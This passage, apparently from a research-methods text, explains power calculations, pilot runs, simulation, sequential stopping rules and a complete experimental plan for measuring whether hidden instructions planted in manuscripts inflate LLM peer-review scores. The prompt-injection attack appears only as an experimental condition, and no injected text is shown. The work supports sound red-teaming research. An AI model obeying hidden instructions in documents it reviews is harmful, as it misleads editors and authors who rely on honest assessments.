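With 25 conversations per cell, Leins and colleagues can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations between two cells. But their factorial design lets them compare 400 conversations with 400 when they test the timing of reminders, which lowers the detectable difference to about 0.2. All the conversations follow one scenario, in which a student with ADHD talks about the school day, so this precision applies only to that scenario.

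Tomazini and colleagues report a power calculation in their main text, while these three medical and persona studies do not. They calculated that 45 manuscripts for each combination of specialty and publication status would give 90% power to detect a change in at least 10% of verdicts. But chance alone could have changed up to 25.5% of GPT-4's verdicts, so a more useful calculation would have started from the rate at which verdicts changed between two runs of the unaltered manuscripts.

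### Pilot runs and simulated experiments

A pilot is a small trial run that provides values for σ and τ. The experimenter estimates σ² from the spread of repeated runs within each version, and then subtracts its contribution from the variance of the manuscripts' average differences:

τ² = variance of the differences − 2σ²/*r*.

Suppose a pilot has ten manuscripts with three runs per version. If σ² is 0.25 and the differences have a variance of 0.52, then τ² is 0.52 − 0.17 = 0.35 and τ is about 0.6. This estimate is rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten values can easily be only a little over half the true one, so planning for a somewhat larger τ is sensible.

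The average effect in the pilot is too noisy to use for planning. In this example, its standard error is √(0.52/10) = 0.23 points, so a true effect of 0.3 could easily be estimated as 0 or 0.7. The main experiment should use different manuscripts from the pilot.

For designs that don't fit a formula, the experimenter can simulate the experiment. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the method: generate random data many times, fit the model to each set and count the significant results. For an experiment on hidden instructions, the steps are:

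1. Draw a control score level and a true effect for each manuscript, using the pilot's values.
2. Draw the individual runs, round them to the permitted scores and remove some as refusals.
3. Run the planned analysis and record whether it gives a significant result.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repeats of the simulation, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Running the simulation again with an average effect of zero shows whether the analysis gives false alarms more than 5% of the time. This check is particularly useful for scores near the top of the scale, where the formulas are least reliable.

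### Adding runs until the result is significant

If an experiment ends with *P* = .08, adding runs and testing again makes a false positive more likely. This is especially tempting when a run costs a few cents. Each new test is another chance for noise to bring *P* below .05, and the experimenter stops as soon as it does. Even if there is no effect, *P* will eventually fall below .05 if the experimenter keeps going long enough.

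The standard remedy is to plan the number of tests in advance and use a stricter limit for each. The statistician Stuart Pocock calculated in 1977 what constant limit keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. For tests after equal batches of data:

| Planned tests | False alarms if every limit is .05 | Pocock's limit for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | .050 |
| 2 | 8% | .029 |
| 3 | 11% | .022 |
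| 5 | 14% | .016 |
| 10 | 19% | .011 |

Testing after each batch requires a larger maximum number of runs. In the half-point example, five tests, one after every 16 runs per group, raise the maximum from 64 runs per group to about 80. If the effect is as large as most hidden instructions had on older models, the experiment will usually stop after the first batch. An experiment that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, so the report should say when and why it stopped.

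Each batch has to include every condition. For a claim about manuscripts in general, it also has to consist of new manuscripts.

### A complete plan

The experiment planned below tests whether a hidden instruction raises review scores and whether a strict prompt changes that effect. For both questions, the smallest effect worth detecting is half a point on a five-point scale.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
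|---|---|
| Factors | 3 providers × 2 prompts (neutral, strict) × 3 versions (unaltered, harmless hidden sentence, hidden instruction) = 18 cells |
| Inputs | 40 manuscripts from several fields |
| Prompt wording | A different wording of each prompt for every manuscript, shared by all its versions and all providers |
| Runs | 3 per cell for each manuscript, each in a new conversation |
| Main outcome | Score from 1 to 5, averaged over the three runs |
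| Main tests | 6 paired *t*-tests across manuscripts, with Holm's correction |
| Secondary outcomes | Acceptance rate, refusals |
| Stopping rule | No tests before the last run |
| Total calls | 18 × 40 × 3 = 2,160 |

Three of the main tests compare the instruction with the harmless sentence under the neutral prompt, one for each provider. The other three test whether that difference changes under the strict prompt. Comparing the harmless sentence with the unaltered version shows whether inserting a harmless sentence has an effect. Sign-flip tests on the same 40 differences check the *t*-tests and also suit the acceptance rates.

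Each provider has its own queue. The program takes the manuscripts in random order and makes all six calls for one manuscript, one per condition, before starting the next. It goes through the whole set three times, on different days. That makes 120 groups of six calls per provider, so rotating the order of the conditions puts each one in each position 20 times.

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, the standard error of each provider's effect is 0.11 points. The power to detect an effect of half a point is about 94%, even at Holm's strictest limit, .0083. For the change between prompts, each manuscript contributes a difference of differences, with a variance of τ² + 4σ²/*r*. If that change also varies between manuscripts with a standard deviation of 0.6, its standard error is 0.13 and the power is about 84%.

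The total of 2,160 calls is the same as Tomazini and colleagues' and probably the same as Choi and colleagues'. A pilot with ten other manuscripts and two runs per cell adds 18 × 10 × 2 = 360 calls, for a total of 2,520. If the pilot suggests that τ is closer to 0.9, the experiment needs about 60 manuscripts, because with 40 the power to detect the change between prompts would stay below 80% no matter how many runs were added.
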